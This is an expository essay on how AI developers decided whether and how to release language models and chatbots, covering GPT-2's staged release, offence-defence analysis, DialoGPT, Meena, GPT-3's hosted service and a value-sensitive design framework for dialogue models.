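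At first, Zellers published only the smaller Grover models and sent the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking who they were. He disliked this arrangement because it was slow and his group had made up the rules alone. He wanted the research community to agree on rules that would discourage anyone from publishing an attack before a defence was ready. Reviewers might, for example, vote on whether to release a model. Months later, his group released the largest model, reasoning that other large models were public by then and that releasing theirs would do little harm.

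Shevlane once asked Zellers why releasing a generator with its detector was safer than releasing 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers said he would not give everyone machine guns, but he would open them up to researchers. That answer supports broad research access, but it gives little reason to let anyone download the weights.

### When publication helps attackers more

People who favoured openness often borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find in software. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether that reasoning applies to AI. Publishing flaws works for software because a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. When a security researcher did the same for physical locks in 2003, publishing a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, locksmiths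 called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building.

To judge a particular case, Shevlane and Dafoe compared how much publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people trying to stop them. The table turns their variables into questions and applies them to the full release of a news generator such as Grover in 2019.

| Question | A news generator in 2019 |
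|---|---|
| Could attackers discover it themselves or get it from each other? | Governments probably could; a small-time spammer probably could not |
| Would they understand it and be able to use it? | Many could if they had the weights and working code |
| Is what the makers publish enough to do harm? | Not alone; someone must still choose the message, check the articles and spread them |
| Can attackers use defensive knowledge? | Yes, by screening their articles with the detector |
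| Would defenders have it anyway? | Large platforms could build their own; most academics could not |
| How many more people would work on a defence? | At least the 30 teams that received the largest Grover |
| Is there a good defence? | A partial one, which weakens against larger generators |
| Is the defence easy to spread? | No; every platform would have to run it, and readers would have to care |

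The attackers in OpenAI's middle tier could use a model but not make one. They are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone", where publication makes the most difference. Who is in this zone depends on what developers publish. A new idea mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who cannot pay for the training. OpenAI had already described how GPT-2 worked, so the dispute over its weights was mostly about people who could not pay to train it themselves.

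The answers about defence are the least encouraging. People who misuse text generators exploit ordinary social habits, which a software update can't change. Shevlane and Dafoe cited criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and it would be disruptive to stop. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help misuse more than defence in a significant fraction of cases.

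Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis gives no way of weighing one answer against another, so people who agree on every row can still disagree about release. It also leaves out every benefit unrelated to security, including the scientific ones that Zhang cared about. They told researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do, and to ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. That makes sense if the field is likely to follow, but a laboratory that withholds its work alone may give up the benefits of publication without preventing any harm.

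### Models that only a few companies can study

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 only as a hosted service. That July, Connor Leahy and two others founded EleutherAI to build an open equivalent. Leahy was the German student who had kept a copy of GPT-2 to himself after Jack Clark urged him not to publish it. He now objected to "having everything locked inside industry labs", VentureBeat reported. Stella Biderman, also of EleutherAI, later told a US Senate forum that withholding GPT-3 had stifled research on its abilities, limits and biases.

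EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) argued for release on safety grounds. The group thought a much larger version of the same design might one day be dangerous, and wanted researchers to understand the design before then. Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, and they need large models because some abilities appear only in those. If only the companies that sell these models can examine them, everyone else has to trust what those companies say about the models' flaws. Of the arguments for openness, this one is least weakened by the research on detectors, because it doesn't depend on finding a defence against propaganda.

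EleutherAI also argued that withholding the weights achieved almost nothing. It believed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that making a known design bigger worked very well. Companies in several countries were already training similar models. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do over 99% of the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile.

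These percentages are guesses. If the paper did the damage, the reasoning also implies that researchers should withhold such a paper next time. Leahy seems to have agreed. He told Shevlane that by showing the value of scale, OpenAI had done "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". The guess about the worst 1% also assumes that dangerous people are well funded. People in the Goldilocks zone are not, and in 2022 a lone programmer fine-tuned one of EleutherAI's own models to make GPT-4chan, a bot that posted on the forum 4chan.

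Even EleutherAI, the group most committed to openness, judged models case by case. It would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a model might do. It was confident about models of GPT-3's size because GPT-3 had been in use for a while without catastrophe. GPT-3 had that record partly because OpenAI had released it in a form the company could switch off.

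### Scientists' restraint and rules for everyone else

In *Pretrained AI Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) of Salesforce questioned whether researchers should be making these decisions, because they doubted that scientists could restrain themselves. AI researchers compete for the top of public leaderboards, and when one test becomes too easy they replace it with a harder one. The three argued that people in such a race are badly placed to judge when to stop.

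Varshney and colleagues added that a model's makers cannot foresee its uses. American farmers used the engine of Ford's Model T to run washing machines and butter churns. Similarly, somebody turned a published image program into DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women. Varshney and colleagues therefore wanted users to share responsibility, and wanted someone to monitor models after release, as regulators monitor medicines.

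Keskar and colleagues tried some of this with CTRL. Before release, they imagined how people might misuse it. They published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about their uses of the model. But Salesforce could not recall CTRL's weights the way a regulator can order a dangerous medicine off the market.

Shevlane called the reasoning arguably circular, since Salesforce used the claim that researchers cannot restrain themselves to justify not trying. The underlying point is still a good one, because laws and platform rules apply even to people who never read a release note, and can deal with misuse whichever model someone used. Zellers and colleagues suggested, for example, that platforms screen news articles as YouTube screens videos, with people checking the results. In 2019, though, such measures were mostly proposals, so a laboratory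 that counted on them when it published was relying on protection that mostly did not exist yet.

Salesforce's position had also shifted. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, its chief scientist, Richard Socher, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published CTRL, he wrote that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* (2019) described giving "good actors" the resources they needed, though the weights were available to anyone.

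### Four ideas of science and society

Staged release was based on the view that research can harm society directly and that scientists can and should manage its effects. Shevlane found that many researchers rejected this view. He described four other views of how science and society relate, which help explain why evidence about a particular model so rarely settled the argument.

One argument for publishing models in full was that scientists produce knowledge, which benefits society. Shevlane asked a senior researcher at a large company what they would do with a model they believed was bad for the world. The researcher could not think of such a case, reasoning that knowledge is good on balance. Shevlane objected that a trained model is also a machine, which people can use without understanding it. Its makers often do not understand it either. When he asked researchers how much of their field's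 work could help with surveillance, one laughed and said that probably all of it could.

Some researchers believed that science is powerless and that society decides what a technology does. One professor told Shevlane that you can stab someone in the eye with a pen, and that even a pen's effects depend on things like literacy. A doctoral student expected "everything I do" to be "pretty harmful", but carried on because they thought someone else would do the work otherwise. Shevlane found this view convenient for researchers, since it leaves them with nothing to do about the risks. It is partly right about GPT-2, which others could copy, but it goes too far if it means that laboratories' choices never matter.

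*Society is a threat to science.* Researchers feared that excited news stories would lead to disappointment and then to an "AI winter", a period when funding dries up. They were willing to warn the public that AI systems make mistakes, but much less willing to say, as OpenAI had, that progress itself was dangerous. This is an objection to the publicity. One researcher thought OpenAI was right to withhold the larger model but had explained itself badly and to the wrong audience.

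*Society should take part in the decision.* Salesforce appealed to this idea when it published CTRL. Keskar and colleagues wrote that they had sought review from the Partnership on AI, an association with many non-profit members, rather than govern themselves. They added that the reviewers drew on values "from across society".

A member of the Partnership's staff gave Shevlane a more modest account, saying that the staff had not consulted the member organisations or recommended releasing the model. They gave Salesforce a list of questions, such as why it might regret publication a year later. Salesforce's researchers answered the questions with the company's own ethics team and sent back a summary of their conclusions. When Shevlane asked to see the answers, the company said they were confidential.

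## Chatbots held back, released in part or offered through a service

Chatbot developers worried that they would be blamed for what their systems said, a worry that makers of text generators mostly did not share. Someone who uses GPT-2 to produce propaganda has to do some work and takes at least part of the blame, but a chatbot can insult a person who has only said hello. Microsoft, for example, had to apologise for its chatbot Tay. Several developers acted as if they should release only as much of a system as they could take responsibility for. None of them stated this as a principle, but it shows in what they left out of each release and in their release notes, most of which are only a paragraph or two long.

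| Model | Published | Withheld | Reason given | Harms named | What the reported tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's conversational model, May 2019 | Training code, a demo, advice on the limits of chatbots | Some internal language models | General caution | People misunderstanding what chatbots can do | Quality of conversation, in a competition |
| DialoGPT, November 2019 | Weights in three sizes, training code | Decoding code; the demo was by invitation | Occasional toxic replies | Offence, gender and other biases, agreement with unethical statements | Relevance, informativeness, likeness to a human |
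| Meena, January 2020 | A paper and a blog post | Weights and any public demo | Unsolved problems of safety and bias | "Safety and bias", without detail | Whether replies made sense and were specific |
| BlenderBot, 2020 | Weights, code and safety notes | None of the main parts | Helping other researchers | Unsafe replies | How engaging and human the chatbot seemed |
| LaMDA, announced 2021 | Descriptions of the model | Weights and public access | Safety research at an early stage | Violent content, slurs, hateful stereotypes, profanity, false claims | Quality, safety, agreement with known facts |

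Dinan and colleagues observed that the usual ways of scoring a chatbot, by how human or engaging it seems, do not directly account for safety. Most entries in the last column fit that description.

Three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Hugging Face published an ethical analysis of its own conversational model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-2 (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), counted Hugging Face among those with a similarly cautious attitude, because it held back some of its models and explained the limitations of chatbots. The explanation was the more original measure, since OpenAI had mostly worried about people misusing GPT-2, while Hugging Face also considered people who might believe a chatbot. Neither measure restrained anyone who already had the published model, because they could build it into another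 program without including the explanation.

### The code missing from DialoGPT

Microsoft's researchers built DialoGPT by training models of GPT-2's design on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They published the weights but withheld the decoding code, which uses the model's probabilities to choose the words of a reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give "occasional toxic outputs" as the reason in a footnote to *DialoGPT*.

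They described the possible harms with unusual precision. They wrote that, besides causing offence and repeating biases, the model might "express agreement with propositions that are unethical, biased or offensive". More than a year later, Dinan and colleagues named this harm the yea-sayer effect.

Zhang and colleagues had tried to clean the training data. They left out many Reddit forums known for offensive content and removed any exchange in which the reply contained a phrase from a long blocklist. This should help stop a chatbot from swearing, but it does much less to stop it from agreeing with offensive remarks, because the blocklist applied only to the reply. If one person posted something hateful and another answered "so true", the exchange could stay in the data unless it came from an excluded forum. Dinan and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which a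 simple model trained on filtered data was less offensive itself but still responded badly to abuse.

The DialoGPT team also did not report a test for agreement, although it had clearly named the yea-sayer effect. Three judges compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts for relevance, informativeness and likeness to a human. The team had filtered its data mainly against a different harm.

The missing decoder code restrained people very little, because a decoder is easy to write and OpenAI had published one for GPT-2 in February 2019. By 6 January 2020, about two months after the release, Microsoft was listing outsiders' substitutes on DialoGPT's GitHub page, including one that ran the model as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The project's web page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), links to a ten-line script from Hugging Face's team. In March 2020, Microsoft added that it should be easy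 to chat with the model using "several lines of code".

Shevlane concluded that leaving out the decoder code was no solution, because it blocked all text, harmless or not, until a user found a decoder, and then blocked none. He allowed that people determined enough to look for the code might be more responsible than average, but following a link to ten lines of code takes little determination. The arrangement may even have made some conversations worse, because Microsoft's own demo, which had controls on toxic replies, was open only to people it invited. Everyone else had to use a substitute decoder and add any such controls themselves.

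Zhang and colleagues said they were publishing DialoGPT largely so that researchers could investigate its offensive and biased replies. If the restriction had worked, it would have defeated that purpose, because researchers would have had no replies to study.

Microsoft's explanations also aren't entirely consistent. The footnote gives toxicity as the reason for leaving out the decoder, while the project page says it was left out because the project was about research on training. The paper's conclusion describes DialoGPT as "fully open-sourced and easy to deploy". Both the paper and the project page put the "onus" of writing a decoder on the user, and on GitHub Microsoft disclaimed responsibility for anything other people generated. By leaving out the last few lines of code, the company could publish a working chatbot and describe it as an unfinished component. That is a poor way to apply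 the principle that makers should release only what they can answer for, because a maker can always reduce its responsibility by leaving out a part, even a trivial one.

### Opposite decisions about similar chatbots

Google withheld its chatbot Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 341 gigabytes of social media conversations. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explained the decision in two sentences near the end of a blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Because of the challenges of safety and bias, they wrote, Google was not releasing a demo for outside researchers. They added that it was still weighing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights, and might do so in the coming months.

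This order is odd because a company can switch off a demo but cannot recall weights, so a company worried about the public should find the demo easier to approve. One possible explanation is that a demo's replies all appear publicly under Google's name, as Tay's posts had appeared under Microsoft's, whereas researchers who run the weights themselves take some of the blame. Adiwardana and Luong did not explain the choice. They also did not say whom Meena might hurt or how, so the note is weak as a forecast, although Google acted on it more fully than Microsoft had.

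The tests they reported would not have helped with the decision. Paid workers held about 100 conversations with each chatbot, all starting with "Hi!", and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. The score is the average of the two:

score = (share of replies that make sense + share that are specific) / 2

The full version of Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people. A cruel reply could count towards the score as much as a kind one if it made sense and fitted the conversation. The workers were making ordinary conversation, so they had no particular reason to provoke the chatbot as Twitter's users had provoked Tay.

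Because Google did not release Meena, outsiders could not misuse it or look for its faults. Within about three months, Facebook published BlenderBot, whose largest version had 9.4 billion parameters, along with its code and some notes on safety. The argument for such a release, which Zhang and colleagues had also made, is that other researchers can help fix a chatbot's faults only if they have the model. Safety notes can help those researchers, but they do not stop a careless developer from connecting the model to a public website.

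Dinan and colleagues later treated DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot as one kind of system with the same dangers. Yet Microsoft had released DialoGPT without a decoder, Google had released nothing of Meena that anyone could run, and Facebook had released every important part of BlenderBot. The technology hardly explains such large differences, which seem to reflect what each company thought it would be held responsible for and how much it valued outside help.

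Google also withheld its next chatbot, LaMDA, but this time it said more about the risks. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) describes training the model to avoid violent or gory content, slurs, hateful stereotypes and profanity. It also describes measuring how often the model's factual claims agreed with outside sources, because such models often say plausible things that are false. In two years, Google had gone from naming safety as a problem to measuring it, though it called its work on a practical measure of safety "very early". Its limited trust in that measure was a better reason for withholding a chatbot than the one it gave for Meena.

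### How people used GPT-3 without having it

Until 2020 a developer who wanted outsiders to make serious use of a model usually had to let them download it. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI instead announced a hosted service for GPT-3, in which customers sent text and received the model's continuation. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2.

This worked largely because GPT-3 needed little adaptation. Developers usually fine-tuned their own copy of earlier models for each task, so they needed the weights. With GPT-3, they could often describe the task and include a few examples in the text they sent. This is called prompting, and it in effect programs the model without access to its weights. Shevlane gives an example from the GPT-3 paper in which the user asks for a translation from English to French, shows that "sea otter" becomes "loutre de mer", and then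 writes "cheese". The model should continue with "fromage".

People could type into a web page, which OpenAI called the Playground, or connect their own software. They could choose the size of the model, the length of the answer and how random its choice of words should be. They could also see the probabilities of the five most likely words or word fragments at each point. OpenAI probably set the limit at five to protect the model, because a rival can train a copy on a model's outputs, and the probabilities make especially good training material. OpenAI also capped each customer's use, which slowed copying.

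OpenAI controlled the service at several points:

- *Joining.* Until November 2021, people had to apply and wait. After that, anyone in an approved country could open an account.
- *Launching a product.* Developers had to describe their application before the public could use it. OpenAI asked who the users would be, how risky the application was and what the developer would do about misuse.
- *Running it.* Staff sometimes tried an application themselves, using test accounts, and checked whether it still followed the rules. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI built programs to look for particular kinds of text, such as political propaganda.
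- *Cutting off access.* In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) said it would do this for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement.

A key factor in OpenAI's reviews was how open-ended an application was. A program that lets anyone generate unlimited text on any subject is almost as easy to misuse as GPT-3 itself. A program that writes short product descriptions, with a person checking each one, is much safer, even though it uses the same model.

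### Judging uses instead of whole models

OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. And OpenAI felt it was "inherently safer" to release GPT-3 in a way it could change if something went wrong, because it was hard to predict what people would do with the model.

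Shevlane developed the last reason into the best case for hosted access. With GPT-2, OpenAI could choose only which sizes to publish, and a smaller model is worse at writing both poems and propaganda. The service let OpenAI allow poems but forbid propaganda, give approved customers the largest model immediately, and tighten the rules later, whereas it could not undo any step of GPT-2's release.

Having finer controls also led OpenAI to consider more harms. Surveillance had dropped out of the discussion of GPT-2 because withholding the model would not have reduced it. The rules for GPT-3 covered extracting personal information from data, sorting people by protected characteristics such as race, and diagnosing illness. GPT-2 could probably have done several of these things, at least badly. Shevlane thought that developers pay attention to the risks they can do something about. He acknowledged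 that GPT-3's greater ability and an extra year of thinking may also explain the longer list. His explanation fits the chatbots too, since Microsoft could describe the danger of a chatbot agreeing with its users but had no controls on DialoGPT to reduce that danger.

OpenAI's controls were limited because the company could see the text but often not what a customer did with it. One student, for example, posted GPT-3's essays as if a person had written them. Cameron, the senior member of OpenAI's staff whom Shevlane interviewed, also found it very difficult to draft legal terms that would let a researcher show GPT-3 to friends or quote it in a paper, but forbid the same person from asking it about Muhammad in front of an audience at a talk in London.

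Hosted access also protects people only while nobody offers an equivalent model without such controls. Other groups had published copies of GPT-2 within four to seven months, but in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Shevlane wrote that nobody had yet published an equivalent for free download. Then Meta released OPT, a model of the same size. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, saw this as a sign that leaving such decisions to a few rich companies had never been sustainable. But two years is a long time in this field, and OpenAI used that time to learn how people behaved with the model.

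Later experience gives the argument some support. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and cut off their access. They could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. Staged release had offered almost no protection against such groups. However, OpenAI was defending its own way of doing business, and the case does not cover hackers who used other models or whom OpenAI failed to notice.

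### What researchers lost

The service was open to more scientists than the GPT-2 partnerships had been, but it gave them less access than a download would have. Cameron told Shevlane that more than 15 universities were using it within months of the launch, whereas GPT-2 had four partner institutions. OpenAI could admit more academics because it no longer had to trust them with the model's files. Outsiders used the service to measure how truthful GPT-3's answers were and to show that the model was biased against Muslims. Some users were also better than OpenAI's own researchers at getting it to write computer code.

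By September 2020 tens of thousands of people had applied to the academic programme, and OpenAI was starting with "a very limited number". Connections seem to have helped. One researcher complained on Twitter about not having access, and the next day thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for providing it. Shevlane got access after asking to interview someone at the company. Even after the waiting list ended, the service was not available in China or Russia.

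Researchers given access to GPT-3 could study only its behavior. Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, acknowledged that they could not change the weights freely, remove parts of the network or inspect its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Robin thought this mattered less than it seemed, because scientists still understood little about small models and could do such work on those. This is a reasonable answer for some questions, but it does not satisfy people who, like EleutherAI, want to understand abilities that appear only in large models.

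BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face organised to build an open model, raised the further objection that even researchers with access to models such as GPT-3 did not get the training data or the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Without those, a researcher can show that GPT-3 is biased but will struggle to find out where the bias came from or when the model acquired it. OpenAI could have given selected researchers much of this material without opening the service to misuse by everyone, so the objection is partly to how OpenAI ran the service rather than to hosting itself.

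Reproducibility is harder to fix. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was "constantly upgrading" the technology. Upgrades are good for a business, but once the company changes or retires the model behind the service, nobody can repeat earlier experiments to check their results. By contrast, anyone who kept the GPT-2 files can still run them. OpenAI could reduce the problem by keeping old versions available, but researchers would depend on its willingness to pay for that. By 2024 OpenAI itself was listing research on the inside of models among the benefits of publishing weights.

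Hosting a model also changes who can look for misuse. When OpenAI released GPT-2, its staff had to search public forums for signs of abuse, and anyone else could do the same. With GPT-3, the best evidence was in OpenAI's own records, so the company knew much more than before, while outsiders had to rely on what it reported.

### Selling access and preventing misuse

Critics could point out that this caution was also good for business. TechTalks, a technology site, wrote in 2020 that there were clear signs OpenAI was turning at least partly into a product company. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before and had built it a supercomputer. According to Cameron, the service began around January 2020 as an internal tool that let more staff experiment with GPT-3. People noticed only after that that it might be good enough to sell, and that showing Microsoft they could make money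 would help the relationship.

The sales effort worked against another of OpenAI's precautions. Some staff worried that GPT-3 would encourage a race towards more powerful systems, so they delayed the paper and deliberately made it dull, with few examples of what the model could write. But the company then launched a product and needed customers for it. In July 2020 early users posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing software, and it became one of the most talked-about AI systems to date.

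Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 against using fear of misuse as a cover for commercial secrecy. OpenAI did not quite do that with GPT-3, since it listed money first among its public reasons for withholding the weights. But its mixed motives make the decision weak evidence of restraint. A company must control access to a model to charge for it, so OpenAI would probably have kept the weights private even if it had thought GPT-3 harmless. Withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI complaints and no revenue, so that earlier decision is better evidence that its staff were worried.

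The controls could be useful even though the motives for them were mixed. One language researcher told Shevlane that OpenAI was taking responsibility for how everyone would use its model, "which is a very strong responsibility". No publisher of weights had accepted comparable responsibility, and Microsoft had expressly refused it for DialoGPT. The two motives conflict when a paying customer's product turns out to be harmful. Shevlane noted that OpenAI would have a reason to hesitate over a ban, because it would disrupt customers' businesses, and he expected the company to ask for changes instead in most cases. OpenAI would judge whether those changes were enough, and no outside body had the power to review its decision.

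## Deciding by value-sensitive design: the 2021 framework for dialogue models

By late 2020 OpenAI was reviewing its customers' products one at a time, but researchers who built dialogue models had no agreed way of deciding whether to release them. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University and Emily Dinan of Facebook were the contacts for an online workshop on safer chatbots that October, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' announcement, *1st Safety for Conversational AI workshop* (2020). In July 2021 Rieser, Dinan and five colleagues published a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Three of the seven worked at Facebook, which had already released BlenderBot in full.

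Dinan and colleagues took their approach from value-sensitive design, a method that researchers had been developing since the mid-1990s and had used on technologies such as web browsers and medical implants.

### How value-sensitive design works

A value, in this method, is anything that "a person or group of people consider important in life". Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, gave examples that run from friendship and clean air to morning tea, though they cared most about values with moral weight, such as privacy. They held that the properties of a technology make some values easier to realise and others harder. Designers who use the method move back and forth between three kinds of investigation:

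- In a *conceptual* investigation, they work out whom the technology affects, what those people value and where the values conflict.
- In an *empirical* investigation, they study the people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation.
- In a *technical* investigation, they study the technology, to see which values its features support or hinder, or they build features that support a chosen value.

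An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how the three fit together. The team first broke informed consent into five criteria. The website should disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user should understand them, be competent to decide, be free from coercion, and have a clear chance to refuse. The team then checked two popular browsers against these criteria. As late as 1999, both accepted every cookie by default without telling new users.

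Next the team altered a browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived. Trials with users during this work led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its original definition, because people who face constant requests for consent may start answering without thinking.

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) distinguished direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. A chatbot's indirect stakeholders might include the user's family or an ethnic group the chatbot insults. Designers should justify which groups they involve and leave out, and be open about their own values.

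The survey also describes "value dams and flows", a way of choosing between possible features when people disagree. Designers first discard any option to which even a small share of people strongly object (a dam). From the rest they favour the options that many people like (a flow). In symbols, for each option d:

keep d only if o(d) < t, then prefer options with a larger a(d)

Here o(d) is the share of people who strongly object, a(d) is the share who find the option appealing, and t is the threshold. Researchers used the method to rule out security features that patients with implanted heart devices found objectionable, and to decide what a phone app should not tell parents about their teenagers.

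The dams and flows method gives a determined minority a veto, which protects people whom a majority vote would overrule. Friedman and colleagues called the right threshold for a veto an open research question, though projects had used about 7% to 10% as a rule of thumb. Dinan and colleagues described the method approvingly but did not make it a step in their own procedure.

### Three ways a reply can do harm

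Dinan and colleagues needed to say what could go wrong, and they sorted harmful replies into three effects.

In the *instigator* or Tay effect, the system produces the harmful content itself, as when Tay posted that feminists should burn in hell. Whether content is harmful can also depend on the audience. The chatbot ALANA, reading out a newspaper story, announced that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which is unsuitable for young children.

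In the *yea-sayer* or ELIZA effect, the system goes along with something harmful the user says, or answers it badly. ELIZA was Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which rephrased users' own words and returned them without understanding them. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women" and added a sad face. Harmful remarks from users are routine. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5% and 30% of what users say to chatbots is abusive.

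In the *impostor* effect, the system gives unsafe advice. A participant in a 2018 study told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that they could drink until then. The researchers classed the potential harm as death.

Of the three effects, text generators share only the instigator effect with chatbots. Cleaner training data may reduce it, but a chatbot can avoid the other two only if it recognises the kind of situation it is in. Dinan and colleagues suggested detecting emergencies and giving a reply that experts had written in advance, such as the emergency services' number.

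All three effects concern individual replies, so none covers a case where each reply is harmless but a year of such replies leaves someone worse off.

Dinan and colleagues also listed several problems that they placed outside their scope, with a short account of each:

- *Privacy leaks.* People can sometimes extract personal information from a model's training data. Users had accused the makers of the chatbot Lee-Luda of exposing theirs.
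- *Performance bias.* A system may work less well for minority groups. Some filters, for example, mistake African American English for abuse.
- *Environmental cost.* Training large models uses a lot of energy.
- *Trust and relationships.* Users should know that they are talking to a machine, and may still form human-like relationships with it, which can help or harm them.
- *Sensitive topics.* Some developers may not want their chatbot to discuss politics, religion or dating at all.

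One paper can't cover everything, and most of these subjects had their own researchers. The exclusion of relationships is harder to defend, because when Dinan and colleagues discuss conflicting values, their most frequent example is a chatbot that keeps lonely people company. They worried that it might create "an unhealthy reliance on a bot", but they gave that harm no category and no test.

### Eight parts and two kinds of release

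Dinan and colleagues explain the procedure's eight parts through two imaginary cases. In both, a group has trained a dialogue model with several billion parameters, mostly on English conversations from the internet, and has published a peer-reviewed paper about it. In the first case, the group wants to publish the weights so that academics can reproduce the work. In the second, it also wants to open a small demo on a website.

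| Part | Publishing the weights | Opening a small demo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Let researchers repeat the work and build on it; expect that someone may turn it into a product | Collect conversations for research, with consent, or show the public what chatbots can and cannot do |
| 2. Audience | Hard to predict in size; probably people with technical skill | As large as the group allows; may include people who know little about AI |
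| 3. Envisioning impact | Look at what similar models led to, and ask how this one differs | The same |
| 4. Investigating impact | Estimate how often the model behaves badly, and when | The same, plus a trial with a few people who resemble the intended audience |
| 5. Wider viewpoints | Talk to outside researchers and potential users, or hold a workshop | Gather comments from people in the trial |
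| 6. Policies | A restrictive licence, release on request, or staged release | An age limit, a password, a cap on the number of users, the right to withdraw access |
| 7. Transparency | A model card, which documents the model's proper uses and test results | A short notice saying who runs the chatbot, what it is for, what could go wrong, how to complain, and that it is a machine |
| 8. Feedback | A public page for reporting faults, which someone monitors | A way to report problems from within the chat |

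The first part includes the question of whether the intended use requires releasing the model in this form. The answer could settle some cases immediately. For example, a group that wants to teach the public about chatbots can do that with a demo, so it doesn't need to publish the weights.

The advice on audience is partly about culture. Politeness in Japanese depends on social rank, and some Arabic speakers may find "please" awkward or even rude between close friends, so a chatbot that seems polite in one country may not in another. The more important difference between the cases is the audience's expertise. People who download a model's weights usually understand what they are getting, but they can make the model available to others who don't, as someone did by running DialoGPT on Telegram.

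Dinan and colleagues suggest envisioning the impact by asking how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopia. They also warn against deciding on imagined harms alone, because people judge risks unreliably. We respond more to a vivid story than to a large number, and we feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In surveys, white men rated the same behaviour less risky than women and non-white men did. A development team's estimate of risk therefore depends partly on who is on the team, which is a good argument for the framework's fifth part.

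The two cases differ most in policies and feedback, because researchers can change a demo's terms at any time but cannot recall published weights. Release on request also requires someone to read and judge every application. Dinan and colleagues suggest that researchers in either case might release an improved version if users report faults, but new weights would reach only those who updated.

A group publishing weights can correct little later, so it should demand stronger evidence in the third, fourth and fifth parts than a group opening a demo. Dinan and colleagues admit that the effects of publishing weights are hard to control, but they don't draw this conclusion. If anything, their suggestions for the demo are more thorough, because they suggest a trial run only for the demo.

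### A companion for lonely people

The procedure is easier to judge when a group has something to lose whether or not it releases its model. Suppose a university group has fine-tuned a dialogue model to keep lonely adults company.

*Intended use.* The group has to decide whether the chatbot is meant to fill the gaps between visits from other people or to replace those visits. This affects how the group measures success, because an app that people use for five hours a day is failing at the first purpose but may look successful at the second. The group chooses to fill the gaps. It can study whether the chatbot helps without publishing any weights, so it plans an eight-week demo for 200 people.

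*Audience.* The intended users are lonely adults, who are more likely than most people to be in distress when they use the chatbot. Teenagers may find the page too. The chatbot could also affect relatives and friends who never use it, if a user stops calling them.

*Envisioning impact.* The benefit is company when nobody else is awake. Dinan and colleagues identify most of the harms. Users may lose interest in other people, or lose patience with friends who are sometimes busy or cross. The three effects add more specific dangers. For example, the chatbot might agree with a user who says that nobody would miss them (a yea-sayer effect) or guess about a dose of sleeping pills (an impostor effect).

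*Investigating impact.* The group can send the chatbot a few hundred alarming messages and have people read the replies, but this would not detect reliance, which takes weeks to develop. To study reliance, the group needs to record how often participants see other people before, during and after the trial, and compare them with lonely adults who did not get the chatbot. The tests that Dinan and colleagues published with their paper would not collect this data.

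*Wider viewpoints.* The group consults people who have been lonely, some of their relatives, and clinicians. It asks about a proposed feature, a friendly message to anybody who has not opened the app that day. Strong objections come from 4 of 80 prospective users and 8 of 20 relatives. With a threshold of 10%, the 12 objections in 100 form a dam and the feature has to be dropped. This result depends on whom the group asked and how many of each. If it had asked only the users, 5% would have objected and the feature would have survived. The feature would also have survived if the group had asked the same 20 relatives and 180 users who objected at the same 5% rate, because 17 objections in 200 is only 8.5%.

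*Policies.* The group's policies have to address several conflicts that Dinan and colleagues describe. Recording intimate conversations would help the group build a companion that better relieves loneliness, but users would give up privacy now for a benefit that may come later, possibly to others. The group therefore leaves recording off unless a user turns it on. Another conflict is between letting people choose and protecting them from choices they will regret. A companion that always tells people what they want to hear would be popular, and Dinan and colleagues wondered whether such a system would need regulation "like a drug". They thought well-chosen defaults could ease this conflict, so the group has the chatbot suggest stopping after an hour and lets users switch that off.

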